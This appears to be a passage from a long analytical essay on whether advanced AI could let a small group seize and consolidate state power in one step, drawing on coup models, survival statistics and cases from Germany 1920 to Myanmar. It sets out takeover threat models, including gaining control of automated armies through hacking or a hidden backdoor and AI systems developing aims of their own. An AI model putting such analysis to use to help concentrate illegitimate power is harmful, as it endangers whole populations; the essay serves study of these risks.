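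A leader who is almost strong enough to rule without supporters could still be eliminated. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors in which members of a ruling group can eliminate others if those acting together have more power than those they remove. If four members have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, the first three eliminate the fourth, because their combined power is 12. None of the three wants to side with the strongest member against the rest, because that member would be stronger than any two partners combined and could eliminate them next. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whom the rest of the leadership removed after Stalin's death.

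If AI raised the strongest member's power from 10 to 11, or even 12, the result would be the same. Above 12, the result would reverse, and the strongest member could eliminate all the others. Colleagues who saw that member's power approaching 12 would have good reason to act at once.

In the same model, a partnership between two people of unequal power is never stable, since the stronger one gains by removing the weaker. A group of three can be stable if no member is stronger than the other two combined. If two company founders took over a country with an AI army, they would no longer have to worry about generals and officials, but they would still have to worry about each other. Consolidation would continue until one of them had sole control or they found a way to make betrayal impossible.

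Recruitment is also a problem because, according to Gehlbach and colleagues, people hesitate to help a leader who will have no reason to reward them once secure. Ordinary dictators can reduce this problem. In a model by Roger Myerson, a leader sets up a council where supporters would find out if the leader cheated any of them, and could then all desert together. This makes the leader easier to overthrow, which gives supporters more reason to trust the leader's promises. A ruler who will soon be able to govern alone cannot reassure supporters this way, because mass desertion would do no harm. Plotters who need engineers and officers to install their AI are asking these people to make themselves dispensable, so the plotters would have to deceive them, pay them in advance, or do without them.

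### Guards who are strong enough to take over

In his later book, Svolik (2012) distinguishes two threats to dictators, one from the population and one from the elite. Armed forces protect against the first but add to the second, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one. This is known as the guardianship dilemma. NBER's *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* summarises a model of it by Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni. In the model, a regime that relies on a strong army risks a military takeover unless it pays its soldiers "efficiency wages", which are high enough to make loyalty worthwhile, or gives the army a say in policy.

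*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) models a general's choice between staying loyal and attempting a coup. If the army is *g* times as strong as the ruler's own guard, a coup succeeds with probability *g*/(*g* + 1). Personal rule is worth 1 to the general, the general's present position is worth *v*, and attempting a coup reduces the general's payoff by *c*. With no enemy to consider, the general stays loyal if *v* is at least *g*/(*g* + 1) − *c*. If *c* is 0.1, *v* must be at least 0.4 when the army is as strong as the guard, 0.7 when it is four times as strong, and 0.89 when it is 99 times as strong.

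McMahon and Slantchev's main finding is that a serious outside threat makes a coup less attractive, because a general who takes over must then defeat that enemy. If the army is four times as strong as the guard and the general's present position is worth 0.5, the general will stay loyal if the enemy is at least twice as strong as the army. Coups happen in their model when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat builds too large an army, and a general who knows the threat is smaller can use that army against the ruler.

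Automated forces may not solve the dilemma, because the person who commands the drones might want to rule even though the drones do not. *Liberty by Design* observes that this commander would have no reluctant soldiers to hold back a coup. If automation raises the commander's strength from 4 to 99 times that of the ruler's guard, the price of loyalty rises from 0.7 to 0.89. The last supporter is the most expensive in this model, whereas in selectorate theory each supporter costs the same however few are left.

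A ruler could respond by commanding the drones personally or by building a second automated force to guard against the first. Both make *g* smaller, but both are options only if the ruler can operate the systems without trusting someone else. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, shows why a ruler would be reluctant to share control. Sharing power reassures allies but also makes them better able to overthrow the ruler. In Chad, a 1979 agreement gave the defence ministry to one of three warring parties, and the minister used his troops to attack the government, winning in 1982. In Paine's model, a ruler may prefer to provoke a revolt now and fight it from a strong position. By the same logic, a ruler might refuse allies access to advanced AI even if that made them rebel.

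The dilemma would return in another form if AI systems developed aims of their own. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because states control behaviour by threatening punishment and cannot punish an AI agent. Being unable to punish AI is a serious problem for a ruler whose systems are disloyal, but a ruler has no need to deter systems that reliably obey.

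McMahon and Slantchev's result also creates a tension within the single-step claim. An entrenched ruler has, by definition, no outside enemy capable of removing them, but outside enemies help keep guards loyal. If a few human commanders remain when the last foreign threat disappears, they have more reason to attempt a coup than before.

### When the challenger needs nobody either

A technology that lets one person govern alone may let another person do the same. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, automated armies could make coups more likely because someone might gain control of them through political manoeuvring, hacking, a hidden backdoor or an insider's instructions.

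In the selectorate table, taking power becomes both easier and more rewarding when supporters are not needed. As the coalition shrinks from 500 to zero, the value of the office rises from 500 units to 1,000, and a challenger who would have needed 500 backers needs none. The challenger does not have to win over a deserter, risk betrayal by the people approached, or convince wavering officers that the coup will succeed. If autonomous weapons reach a black market, as Roff assumes they will, they would help challengers as well as rulers.

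If 20 people could each take over without help, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year, the ruler has an 82 per cent chance of lasting one year but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting ten. If successors face the same odds, the average reign is between five and six years. With only one potential challenger, the chance of lasting ten years is about 90 per cent, and with none the ruler cannot be overthrown in this way. Models in which the ruler's coalition vanishes are therefore compatible with both permanent rule and repeated takeovers, depending on assumptions the models leave open.

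The most important question is whether the ruler alone has the necessary AI. In selectorate theory *W*, the size of the winning coalition, belongs to the political system, so it is the same for the incumbent and the challenger. The single-step claim holds only if *W* is close to zero for the ruler and still in the hundreds or thousands for everyone else. In that case the ruler gets the benefits of a tiny coalition while challengers still face all the old difficulties. If several people have AI that is good enough, *W* falls for all of them.

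It also matters whether a usurper could take full command of the AI at once. Many coup plotters have captured an army's headquarters without gaining the soldiers' obedience. But AI systems that obey whoever holds a certain office or password would serve a usurper immediately and completely, so the usurper would start above Svolik's threshold, just as the previous ruler had. A usurper would gain much less by stealing systems that obeyed only one named person. Those systems would also leave nobody in command when that person died, unless the ruler had named an heir, who would then have a motive to hasten the ruler's death.

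Rulers would be safer if they could identify challengers in time. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that any system for predicting disloyalty needs a cut-off. A low one punishes many innocent people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. A ruler who needed no supporters could tolerate more backlash and set a low cut-off. But missing a threat would be worse than it is for a conventional dictator, because one undetected person might be enough to bring the ruler down. Plotters are also rare, so a system would have few examples to learn from. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex about related work by Eddie Yang. It suggests that people in censored societies hide their opinions so well that AI has few examples of dissent to train on and may fail in a crisis. But it is much easier to watch 20 people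 with access to the critical systems than 20,000 officers.

Many people could probably damage an automated state without being able to rule it. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, suggests that such states may find mass protests easy to ignore, while lone hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. A saboteur who shut down the state's drones would not become the next ruler, but might give somebody else a chance to take power.

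If there are 20 possible challengers on the day of the seizure, the new ruler's most urgent task is to reduce that number by cancelling their access, changing the command codes, and arresting or killing them. This might take a few hours if they all worked in one building, and much longer if some of them ran rival companies or commanded separate forces. This is consolidation, even though the ruler has no supporters to win over. The phase would disappear only if there were no possible challengers left before the seizure.

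## What statistics show about the months after a coup

New rulers are vulnerable until they have dealt with everyone able to unseat them, which may make the first months after a coup the most dangerous. Political scientists have tested this with data on hundreds of coups and dictators since the 1940s. The results support it for some kinds of new ruler and contradict it for others.

### How often coups succeed

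*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024) reports 491 coup attempts between 1950 and 2023, of which 245 (49.9 per cent) succeeded, based on Powell and Thyne's updated dataset. These totals may change, because in August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial further revisions. The Cline Center counts 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts since 1945, a similar success rate of about 54 per cent.

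The even success rate covers only the coups that plotters chose to attempt, so another group of officers would not necessarily have an even chance. Attempts are rare, at about four for every 100 country-years. Zhu's dissertation, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, explains this by the consequences of failure, which often include prison, exile or death, so plotters mostly act when they expect to win. Attempts are also concentrated in a few places, with eleven countries accounting for 154 of them, nearly a third of the total. Bolivia had 23, of which 11 succeeded, while all 13 in Venezuela failed.

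Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for seven days, so they record a coup whose leaders fall on the fifth day as a failed attempt, not as a new ruler's fall. Their dataset also leaves out plots that never led to open action, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. The Cline Center lists 281 such conspiracies separately. Powell and Thyne's data therefore exclude the quickest reversals and any real counter-coup plot that a new ruler stopped before the plotters acted.

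### How long the new rulers last

Zhu compared 141 leaders who came to power through a coup with 72 who used an executive coup to stay in office beyond their legal term. This definition of an executive coup is narrow because it excludes a president who strips parliament of its powers but leaves on time. On average, the first group lasted about 5.4 years, and the second lasted about 10.8 years after their legal term ended. The dissertation, which includes a few more leaders, gives 5.6 and 11 years.

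The risk of removal differs by a similar amount. In Zhu's yearly data, coup-installed leaders were forced out 72 times in 794 observations, or about 9 per cent a year, and the other leaders 27 times in 734, or just under 4 per cent. After adjusting for income, growth, population, democracy, political violence and the leader's age, Zhu finds that coup-installed leaders faced 2.4 times the other leaders' risk at any given time.

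Much of this gap may come from the date Zhu counts from. For coup-installed leaders it is the day they take power, but for the others it is the day their legal term would have ended. Xi Jinping, for example, became China's president in 2013 and removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, but Zhu counts from 2023. By that point such leaders have had years to put loyal people in important posts, and the sample leaves out any whom opponents removed earlier. Zhu is therefore comparing new rulers with rulers who have already consolidated much of their power. The comparison is useful evidence about a president who automates the state before breaking with the constitution, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous a general's first months are.

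Zhu also includes only leaders who lasted at least six months. The main sample has 141 coup-installed leaders, although 245 coups succeeded. Some of the missing leaders probably fell or handed over power within six months, and others were probably left out because other data were missing. If the 9 per cent yearly risk had applied from the first day, slightly under 5 per cent of new rulers would have fallen in their first six months, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

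Counter-coups caused only some of these removals, because Zhu also counts leaders who resigned under pressure or fell in other ways. In Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, 158 of the 308 leaders who entered office irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also left irregularly (51 per cent), compared with 14.5 per cent of those who entered regularly. Coups caused 246 of the 374 irregular exits among all leaders, or about two-thirds. If coups caused the same share of irregular exits among leaders who had entered irregularly, roughly a third of those leaders eventually fell to a coup.

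That estimate is uncertain, partly because Zhu gives a much lower total of irregular exits elsewhere in the dissertation. It also covers each leader's whole time in office. A coup against a dictator who has ruled for 15 years is not a counter-coup in the sense used here, so counter-coups must have removed less than a third of new rulers.

Even a successful counter-coup may leave the same group in charge. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz studied 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime. After assassins killed Egypt's President Sadat, for example, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same circle. A small group that controlled a country's AI could likewise stay in power while its members overthrew one another.

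### Why the first years can be relatively safe

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) covers 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Dictators who took power through a coup had a low risk of losing it to another coup at first, but the risk rose quickly. For dictators who came to power in other ways, the risk started high and then fell. The coup-installed rulers were significantly safer than the others for about three years.

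Sudduth argues that a successful coup shows everyone that enough armed people support the new ruler. Officers who might have joined a plot now expect others to stay out of it, so they stay out as well. The coordination problem that Singh describes now protects the people who have just won. This protection wears off because a coup that happened three years ago is poor evidence of who supports the ruler today.

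New rulers can use this period to purge their rivals by dismissing, demoting or replacing them. In Sudduth's model, a coup by rival officers would succeed with probability *p*₁ if they acted now, or *p*₂ if they acted later and the ruler had not purged them. A purge of size *c* lowers the later probability to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). Dismissed officers keep their followers for a while, so the officers can still respond at full strength when the purge begins. They will attack immediately if their chance is better now than once the purge has taken effect, so the largest purge they will tolerate is *c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

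Suppose the officers have a 10 per cent chance of winning now and would have a 40 per cent chance later. The ruler can safely choose *c* = 3, which reduces their later chance to 10 per cent. In the model, what the ruler must pay them depends on their chance of winning, so their later payment also falls to a quarter of what it would have been. If they have a 30 per cent chance now, the ruler can only reduce their later chance to 30 per cent. If they are stronger now than they expect to be later, they attack no matter what the ruler does. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister dismissed his powerful army chief, and the army overthrew the prime minister within 17 hours.

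The data on purges fit this account. Sudduth used news reports to record when dictators removed military officers or the ministers in charge of the security forces, and found purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Dictators who came to power through a coup were most likely to purge at the start of their rule, and purged significantly more than other dictators for about six years. These figures exclude officers who had fought against the coup, and the pattern remained when Sudduth also excluded purges of people connected to the previous government, so new rulers were not simply punishing the losers.

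It is harder to show that being safe leads rulers to purge, since purges may also make them safer. In another test, Sudduth found that dictators were more likely to purge when their risk of a coup was below the usual level for their country. But the statistical model used to estimate this risk already included how the ruler took office and how long ago, so the test is not fully independent. The data are also yearly, so they cannot show whether the danger within the first year comes in the first week or the tenth month.

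Other studies seem to disagree with Sudduth. Zhu's survival curve for coup-installed leaders drops steeply at the start, but Zhu compares these leaders with rulers who had already been in office for years, and counts every kind of forced removal. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, cite earlier work by John Londregan and Keith Poole, who found that a successful coup raises the chance of another for up to six years. This "coup trap" may fit Sudduth's result, because the risk in Sudduth's data rises again within those six years. Londregan and Poole also used a list that, according to Powell and Thyne, mixes coups with other irregular changes of government.

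How rulers come to power also helps predict whether they will be forced out. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, distinguish dictators who forcibly replaced a whole regime from those who took over in an irregular reshuffle among insiders. They estimate that rulers who replaced the regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out. Winning a rebellion, uprising or major coup shows that a ruler has strong supporters, whereas a reshuffle mostly shows that the government is divided. Heirs are vulnerable too, because they have had no chance to prove their strength. Isabel Perón succeeded her husband as president of Argentina and lost power in less than two years.

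An AI-enabled coup might give the new ruler this protection, depending on how the plotters won. If a robot force had defeated the army in the capital, other officers would have good reason to think resistance hopeless. But if the plotters had won by having an AI adviser mislead the officers, the coup would be very weak evidence of the plotters' strength once the officers discovered the deception.

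### When rivals do not expect to recover

Officers in Sudduth's model tolerate a purge because they expect to become strong again. An AI-enabled coup could remove that expectation. Suppose the new rulers have enough AI to hold the capital, and everyone expects them to replace the army within a year. A counter-coup by the officers might have a 10 per cent chance of success now and a 5 per cent chance later, even without a purge. The officers would do better to attack immediately, although they would probably lose.

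Real officers might be more cautious than those in the model, because real plotters often die if they fail, while the model's officers lose only their share of future spoils. The ruler could also hide the plan to replace them or persuade them that it would take longer. Still, a ruler whose AI is close to making the army unnecessary may not get the relatively safe years that appear in Sudduth's data.

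### Whom new rulers purge

Goldring and Matthews studied which colleagues a new dictator removes, using data from 1948 to 2000 on 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, all of which came to power through coups that replaced the whole regime. The dictators purged civilians more often than members who controlled armed forces, probably because they needed those members against uprisings and foreign enemies. Among the members who controlled armed forces, those who had played a major part in the coup were in more danger. They had already shown they were willing to overthrow a ruler. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who took power in Iraq in 1968 with two generals as his main partners, removed both within a few years.

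If AI could do the fighting, a ruler would have much less reason to spare armed colleagues. The engineers and officials who had helped install or command the AI would be in a position like that of al-Bakr's generals, and would know it. They would have taken part in one seizure of power and might have the access needed for another. Goldring and Matthews think their evidence shows that dictators will accept a higher short-term risk of a coup to be safer in the long term, so a purge of these people could be one of the most dangerous moments for the new regime.

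### Rebels who bring their own army

Rebels who win a civil war often replace the state's army with their own. This is the closest historical parallel to a group that takes power and replaces the army with machines. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine compared African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that regimes founded by rebels broke down less often and had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes.

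This stability supports the single-step claim less than it first appears. The rebels arrived with a loyal force and did not have to win over the old army's officers, but Meng and Paine attribute the stability to power-sharing between the rebel leader and the military commanders. Leaders in a long war have to delegate control to commanders to win battles. By the time they take the capital, they have worked together for years, so each side has reason to believe the other's promises. Rebel regimes were more likely than others to appoint a defence minister, usually a senior member of the rebellion. The agreement in Chad that gave the defence ministry to a man who then attacked the government was between warring parties with no such history of cooperation.

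Machines would not provide this kind of trust. If they reliably obeyed one person, that ruler would not need to trust any commanders. If several people had to share control, they would need some other reason to trust each other, and a two-day coup would have given them little time to develop one. African rebel regimes had both a new army and experienced partners, so their record cannot show how stable a regime with only the new army would be.

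The rebels also did much of their consolidation before they seized power, which is common in an executive coup but not in a sudden one. They had built an army, chosen its commanders and fought the old state before they entered the capital. A company that secretly built a robot force might do something similar, but it would not have fought a war with that force or governed any territory.

### The dangers AI would remove and those it would leave

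Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, and that high-ranking officers were the largest group among the leaders. Paine adds in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also be disloyal without staging a coup, by refusing to defend the ruler against a rebellion or popular uprising. If AI replaced the entire army and obeyed the ruler, both dangers would disappear. A group that automated only part of the army would still face them, and disobedience by officials would remain a threat until AI could do their jobs.

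Even if AI could do all this work, a ruler could still lose power in other ways. People with access to the AI could turn on the ruler. Sudduth and Bell argue that a show of strength does little to prevent reshuffles among insiders, because the plotters belong to the coalition that made the ruler strong. It also does little against assassins or powerful foreign states. AI guards and surveillance might make assassination harder, but they would not stop an invasion by a country with better weapons.

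By Zhu's count, coups caused about two-thirds of irregular exits. Preventing coups might reduce the total by less than that, because opponents who could no longer stage one might try something else. Sudduth and Bell suggest that strong support for a ruler may encourage assassination, because assassination lets opponents avoid a direct fight they would lose.

Many rulers also leave without anyone forcing them out. Opponents ousted 73 of the 148 coup-installed leaders in Zhu's dissertation. The rest died in office, stepped down, lost elections, handed power to a chosen successor, or were still in power when the data ended. AI would not by itself prevent deaths in office, but it might make some of the other departures less common, since a ruler who needed no supporters would be under less pressure to keep a promise to hold elections.

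### How far the record applies to countries with advanced AI

Most of this evidence comes from poor countries with weak institutions. None of the eleven countries with the most coup attempts is a leading developer of AI, and Meng and Paine's comparison covers only Africa. Sudduth studied only authoritarian states and left out ten countries, including North Korea and East Germany, because there was too little information about their purges. The data are therefore scarcest for some of the most closed dictatorships, which may be the best guide to how a ruler with extensive surveillance would behave.

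Adjusting for income does not solve the problem. In Zhu's model, each extra $10,000 of income per person lowers a leader's risk of removal by about 6 per cent. Applying that figure to a coup in the United States would mean assuming that a pattern found mostly in much poorer countries also holds at US income levels.

The error could go in either direction. Where the army is small and the ministries are weak, a few officers can take over and a few others can throw them out soon afterwards. A rich country has more courts, agencies, regional governments and large companies that could resist, so consolidation might take longer. But a group able to seize power there might be stronger than the usual coup plotters and have less to fear from a counter-coup.

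Every ruler in these datasets also depended on human soldiers and officials. The figures are most relevant to plotters whose AI is good enough to take the capital but not to run the country, because they would face many of the same kinds of people as earlier coup leaders. There is no historical rate of overthrow for a ruler who could govern without human soldiers and officials.

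## Four seizures and the people who decided them

Individual cases can show whose refusal brought down a particular ruler and whether a machine could have done that person's work, while averages across hundreds of coups cannot. Officials and workers decided the outcome in Germany in 1920, soldiers in the Soviet Union in 1991, fellow officers in Burkina Faso in 2022, and public employees and armed civilians in Myanmar since 2021.

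The sample is lopsided because all four sets of plotters ran into serious trouble. A coup that went smoothly would offer no refusals to study. The cases show that each of these groups can stop a new ruler, but not how often they do. Any account of what AI would have changed is also partly guesswork, especially for 1920.

### Germany, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch began as a dispute over disbanding troops. On 29 February the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the Ehrhardt Marine Brigade, a volunteer unit of 5,000 to 6,000 men, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around Berlin, rejected the order, and on the night of 12 March the brigade marched on the capital at his command. Noske asked his senior commanders to defend the government quarter, and all but two refused to let their men fire on other German troops. The cabinet decided to call a general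 strike and fled. Ten minutes later the brigade was at the Brandenburg Gate, and Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

The navy's commander and the army commands in the east accepted the new rulers, and most other regional commanders sympathised with them but waited to see what would happen.

Kapp had much less success with the people he needed to govern. Several prominent conservatives turned down posts in his government. Officials in the eastern provinces followed him, but senior officials elsewhere mostly waited to see what would happen, and the junior staff stopped work. The workers' strike reached Berlin on 14 March and the whole country a day later. It cut off the capital's utilities, closed the newspapers and left army units in the city communicating by courier. Kapp promised new elections and threatened strikers with death, but neither brought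 them back to work. He gave up on 17 March, four days after taking Berlin. Lüttwitz tried to continue as a military dictator, but his commanders deserted him and he resigned the next day.

AI that could only do office work would probably not have saved Kapp. It could have typed his memos and kept the ministries' accounts, but it would have needed electricity, which the strikers had cut off. He most needed the workers who ran the power stations, waterworks and railways, and much of their work was physical.

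If machines had done that work too, the putsch would probably have outlasted the week. The regional commanders were waiting to see who would win, and an ineffective strike would have given them less reason to abandon Lüttwitz. Kapp would then have had to deal with the elected government, which had escaped to Stuttgart, and with a force of armed workers in the Ruhr industrial region that grew to at least 50,000. The regular army took until 6 April to defeat those workers on behalf of the restored government. Under Kapp it might have taken longer, because the Social Democrats and the unions would have opposed him. AI workers would therefore have given Kapp weeks or months of consolidation, which he might well have survived, instead of a collapse in four days.

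### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet plotters already had formal command of most of the state. Their eight-man emergency committee included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers, and the head of the KGB, the security service. On 18 August they confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea. The next morning they announced a state of emergency and sent tanks from two elite divisions into Moscow.

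The coup plotters did not take the White House, the seat of government of the Russian republic, which had about 51 per cent of the Soviet population. The republic's president, Boris Yeltsin, reached the building on the first morning. Commandos from the KGB's Alpha Group had been near his country house, but nobody ordered them to arrest him. Yeltsin denounced the coup from the top of a tank and called for a general strike. Relatively few workers went on strike, but tens of thousands of people gathered around the building, and one battalion commander moved some of his tanks to their side.

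The committee planned an assault for the night of 20 August. Alpha Group, with an estimated 500 members, was to lead it, supported by another KGB unit, paratroopers and riot police. The commandos' officers thought they could take the building, but only by killing a great many civilians, which they were unwilling to do. The assault never took place, though participants later disagreed about who had received which orders and who had refused them. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. On the morning of 21 August the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

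The plotters never completed the seizure, because a rival government was still issuing orders a short distance from the Kremlin. To complete it, they needed a few hundred people willing to go through a crowd to attack one building. Armed robots that obeyed the committee could have done this without replacing any clerks or miners. Of the four cases, this one most clearly supports the idea that a small, loyal force of machines could make power easier to seize.

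Consolidating that power would have been much harder. Estonia declared independence on 20 August and Latvia on 21 August, and the leaders of several other republics opposed the committee. Even with Yeltsin dead or in prison, the plotters would have had to subdue these governments and find people to run the republics.

Automation would also have left the decision to Yazov. He was defence minister and a member of the committee, and although his officers' reluctance presumably influenced him, he himself gave the order to withdraw. Machines that obeyed him perfectly would have left Moscow just as promptly. A leader who knows that the troops will carry out a massacre may find it easier to order one, but some leaders will still hesitate.

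### Burkina Faso, 2022

Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Sandaogo Damiba overthrew President Roch Marc Christian Kaboré of Burkina Faso on 24 January 2022. He complained that the government had failed to contain a jihadist insurgency in the north, which had begun in 2015. He faced no general strike or rival government, and he ruled through a junta of officers who had backed the coup.

The insurgency continued under Damiba. He took over the defence ministry on 12 September. Two weeks later, insurgents attacked a convoy on its way to the besieged town of Djibo and killed 27 soldiers and 10 civilians. On 30 September Captain Ibrahim Traoré and other members of the junta removed Damiba, 249 days after he took power. Damiba resisted for two days before he resigned and left for Togo. Traoré survived a coup attempt in September 2023 and was still president in 2026.

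In Sudduth's data, dictators installed by coups are relatively safe for about three years, but Damiba fell much sooner. He had justified his own coup by the state of the war, so each defeat gave other officers the same justification for removing him.

To protect Damiba, AI would have had to guard the capital against mutinous troops. A modest number of robots that obeyed only him might have stopped Traoré on the day of the coup. But the human army in the north would still have been losing to the insurgents, and Damiba would have depended on soldiers who wanted him gone. AI that could also defeat the insurgents would have removed the officers' main grievance, although clearing guerrillas from a large rural area would probably take even a very capable force months or years.

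Traoré also belonged to the junta. If its members had shared control of the machines, as juntas usually share command of troops, he might have used the machines against Damiba sooner and removed him in minutes.

### Myanmar since February 2021

Myanmar's army arrested the country's elected leaders, including Aung San Suu Kyi, before dawn on 1 February 2021. Its commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, controlled the capital from that day. The army seized power within hours but still has not consolidated it almost six years later.

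Staff at about forty hospitals and other medical sites announced the next day that they were stopping work. *The Centrality of the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM) in Myanmar’s Post-Coup Era* (2021), an anonymous policy briefing from New Mandala, describes how the strike spread. By early May, according to the teachers' federation, 60 per cent of the 35,000 staff in higher education and 27 per cent of the 450,000 in schools had joined. Strikes by transport, finance and bank employees shut the railways, the international airports and the banking system. In some townships of Yangon and Mandalay, every local ward office joined, although retired soldiers made up most of the department that ran these offices.

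In August 2021 the National Unity Government (NUG), a shadow government opposed to the army, said more than 410,000 of about one million civil servants had taken part. The NUG had a reason to overstate the number, and *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement* (2023) puts it at only "tens of thousands".

By contrast, few members of the security forces defected. About 880 of the country's 84,000 police officers, or roughly 1 per cent, had done so by early March 2021. In August, an army captain who had himself defected estimated that 1,500 soldiers had done the same. That was about half of one per cent of the army, whose strength most analysts then put at 300,000 to 350,000, according to Crisis Group's *The Cost of the Coup* (2021). Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, explains that desertion is very difficult because most soldiers live with their families on bases or in military housing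 under tight security. The soldiers who stayed carried out their orders, and on 27 March they killed at least 158 unarmed civilians.

Myanmar is therefore the closest of the four cases to a coup by a group that has a robot army but no AI officials. The army could shoot strikers but could not make them work. Crisis Group found that the junta ordered private banks to reopen, but the banks could not force their employees to come in. Soldiers and police evicted more than 1,000 railway workers and their families from government housing, and other railway workers still refused to return. Night raids on residential areas also frightened some people who were not on strike into staying home. Six months after the coup, the Taipei Times (2021) reported that the junta lacked the staff to run utilities and collect taxes, and was appealing for medical workers, engineers and IT specialists.

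Yet the strike did not bring down the generals the way a strike had brought down Kapp. Their officers did not desert them, they were willing to kill civilians in large numbers, and they made most of their own light weapons. Crisis Group expected them to fall back on income from gas, timber and gems, which would make them less dependent on a working civilian economy. A group with a fully obedient robot army would also have forces that would not desert it and would kill civilians on its orders, and it too might survive a strike it could not end.

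AI officials would have helped the junta a great deal. Even without a body, AI could have handled payrolls, bank transfers, customs forms and tax records. The strikers' methods of persuasion would not have worked on it. Campaigners published the names and pictures of civil servants who stayed at their desks, and some of these people, including senior medical staff, then joined the strike. But AI without a body could not have unloaded ships, driven trains or treated patients on a ward, and by the end of 2021 war was a larger problem for the junta than the strike.

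The killing of protesters had driven many people to take up arms, often alongside ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. Lucas Myers writes in *Misreading Myanmar's War* (2026) that the rebels took half the country between 2021 and 2023, partly because they adopted drones early. By the end of 2024, analysts thought the army was close to collapse.

The army recovered in 2025 with an advanced drone fleet and a large number of conscripts. DVB's *Nearly 100,000 males ‘conscripted’ into military since 2024 law enforced* (2026) estimates that the army conscripted 96,000 men in 20 intakes, equal to between a quarter and a third of its estimated strength in 2021. Myers thinks China mattered more than the drones or the conscripts. China cut off the rebels' main supply of weapons and pushed two of the strongest ethnic armies into ceasefires.

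Min Aung Hlaing handed command of Myanmar's army to another general in March 2026 and became president after an election the army had arranged. Myers estimated in June that the resistance held between a third and a half of the country. By August the war had killed more than 100,000 people, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar civil war nears a rare opening for talks* (2026), and serious negotiations still looked distant.

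Neither side has won consistently since then. ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) reported that state media announced in November that the army had captured an NUG headquarters and ten other bases about 120 kilometres from Yangon. The NUG and its Karen allies denied this the next day, according to Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026). Later that month, Kachin fighters took an army outpost and cut a supply route from Mandalay, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026). In December, Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reported that an army offensive was going badly in the western state of Rakhine.

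In this war the junta needed more soldiers, rather than more loyal ones. Robots could have served as infantry, but the junta would have needed a very large number of them to hold villages and roads across the country. The early drone war also shows that rebels may get a new military technology first.

### Whether the phases would have merged

If AI had replaced only the people who refused, the new rulers would have got further in all four cases, but someone else could still have stopped them.

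| Case | Whose refusal mattered most | Time from seizure to outcome | Work AI would have had to do | Likely next obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | Junior officials and up to 12 million workers | 4 days | Run ministries, power, water and railways | The government in Stuttgart and armed workers in the Ruhr |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | A few hundred commandos and their officers | 3 days; seizure never complete | Storm one building through a crowd | Republics that opposed the committee |
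| Burkina Faso, 2022 | Officers in the ruler's own junta | 8 months | Guard the capital and fight the insurgents | Anyone else able to command the machines |
| Myanmar, since 2021 | Public employees, then armed rebels | Nearly 6 years so far | Run the civil service, hospitals and transport, and hold the countryside | Rebels with territory and drones of their own |

A few hundred machines might have been enough to complete the seizure in Moscow, while in Myanmar AI would have had to fill hundreds of thousands of civilian jobs and also win a war. Soviet plotters with AI soldiers but no AI workers could therefore have seized power and then ended up roughly where Myanmar's generals did, in charge of the capital but unable to govern much of the country.

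Seizure and consolidation come closest to merging in Burkina Faso, because Damiba faced no mass refusal by officials or workers. If he alone had commanded an automated army on 24 January, no fellow officer could have used troops to remove him. But he would still have had to defeat an insurgency, so consolidation would have lasted as long as the campaign in the north.

To merge the three steps, the rulers in Germany and Myanmar would have needed substitutes for officials and manual workers on the first day, and enough force to defeat an armed uprising quickly. Having only some of these would have helped them less than one might expect, because the jobs depend on one another. Ministries need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel arrives through ports and along roads that somebody must defend.

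### Opponents who have no job to automate

Officials who are replaced can still work for a rival government. In Myanmar, many of those who walked out went to work for the NUG, which made the rector of a medical university, who was on strike, its minister for both health and education. By the end of June 2021, according to New Mandala, 145 interim university councils had signed up to work with the NUG, and about 500 health workers were treating patients through its remote clinic. If the junta had filled their old posts with AI, they would have been just as free to build a rival administration.

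The public can also refuse to use what the state provides. About 90 per cent of Myanmar's 9 million schoolchildren did not enrol for the new school year in June 2021. Some households stopped paying their bills, and bank customers wanted to withdraw their deposits in cash. Replacing teachers and bank clerks with AI would not have changed these people's minds. Such refusal matters most to a ruler who needs people's taxes, savings or skills, so a ruler with automated mines and gas fields could perhaps tolerate empty schools.

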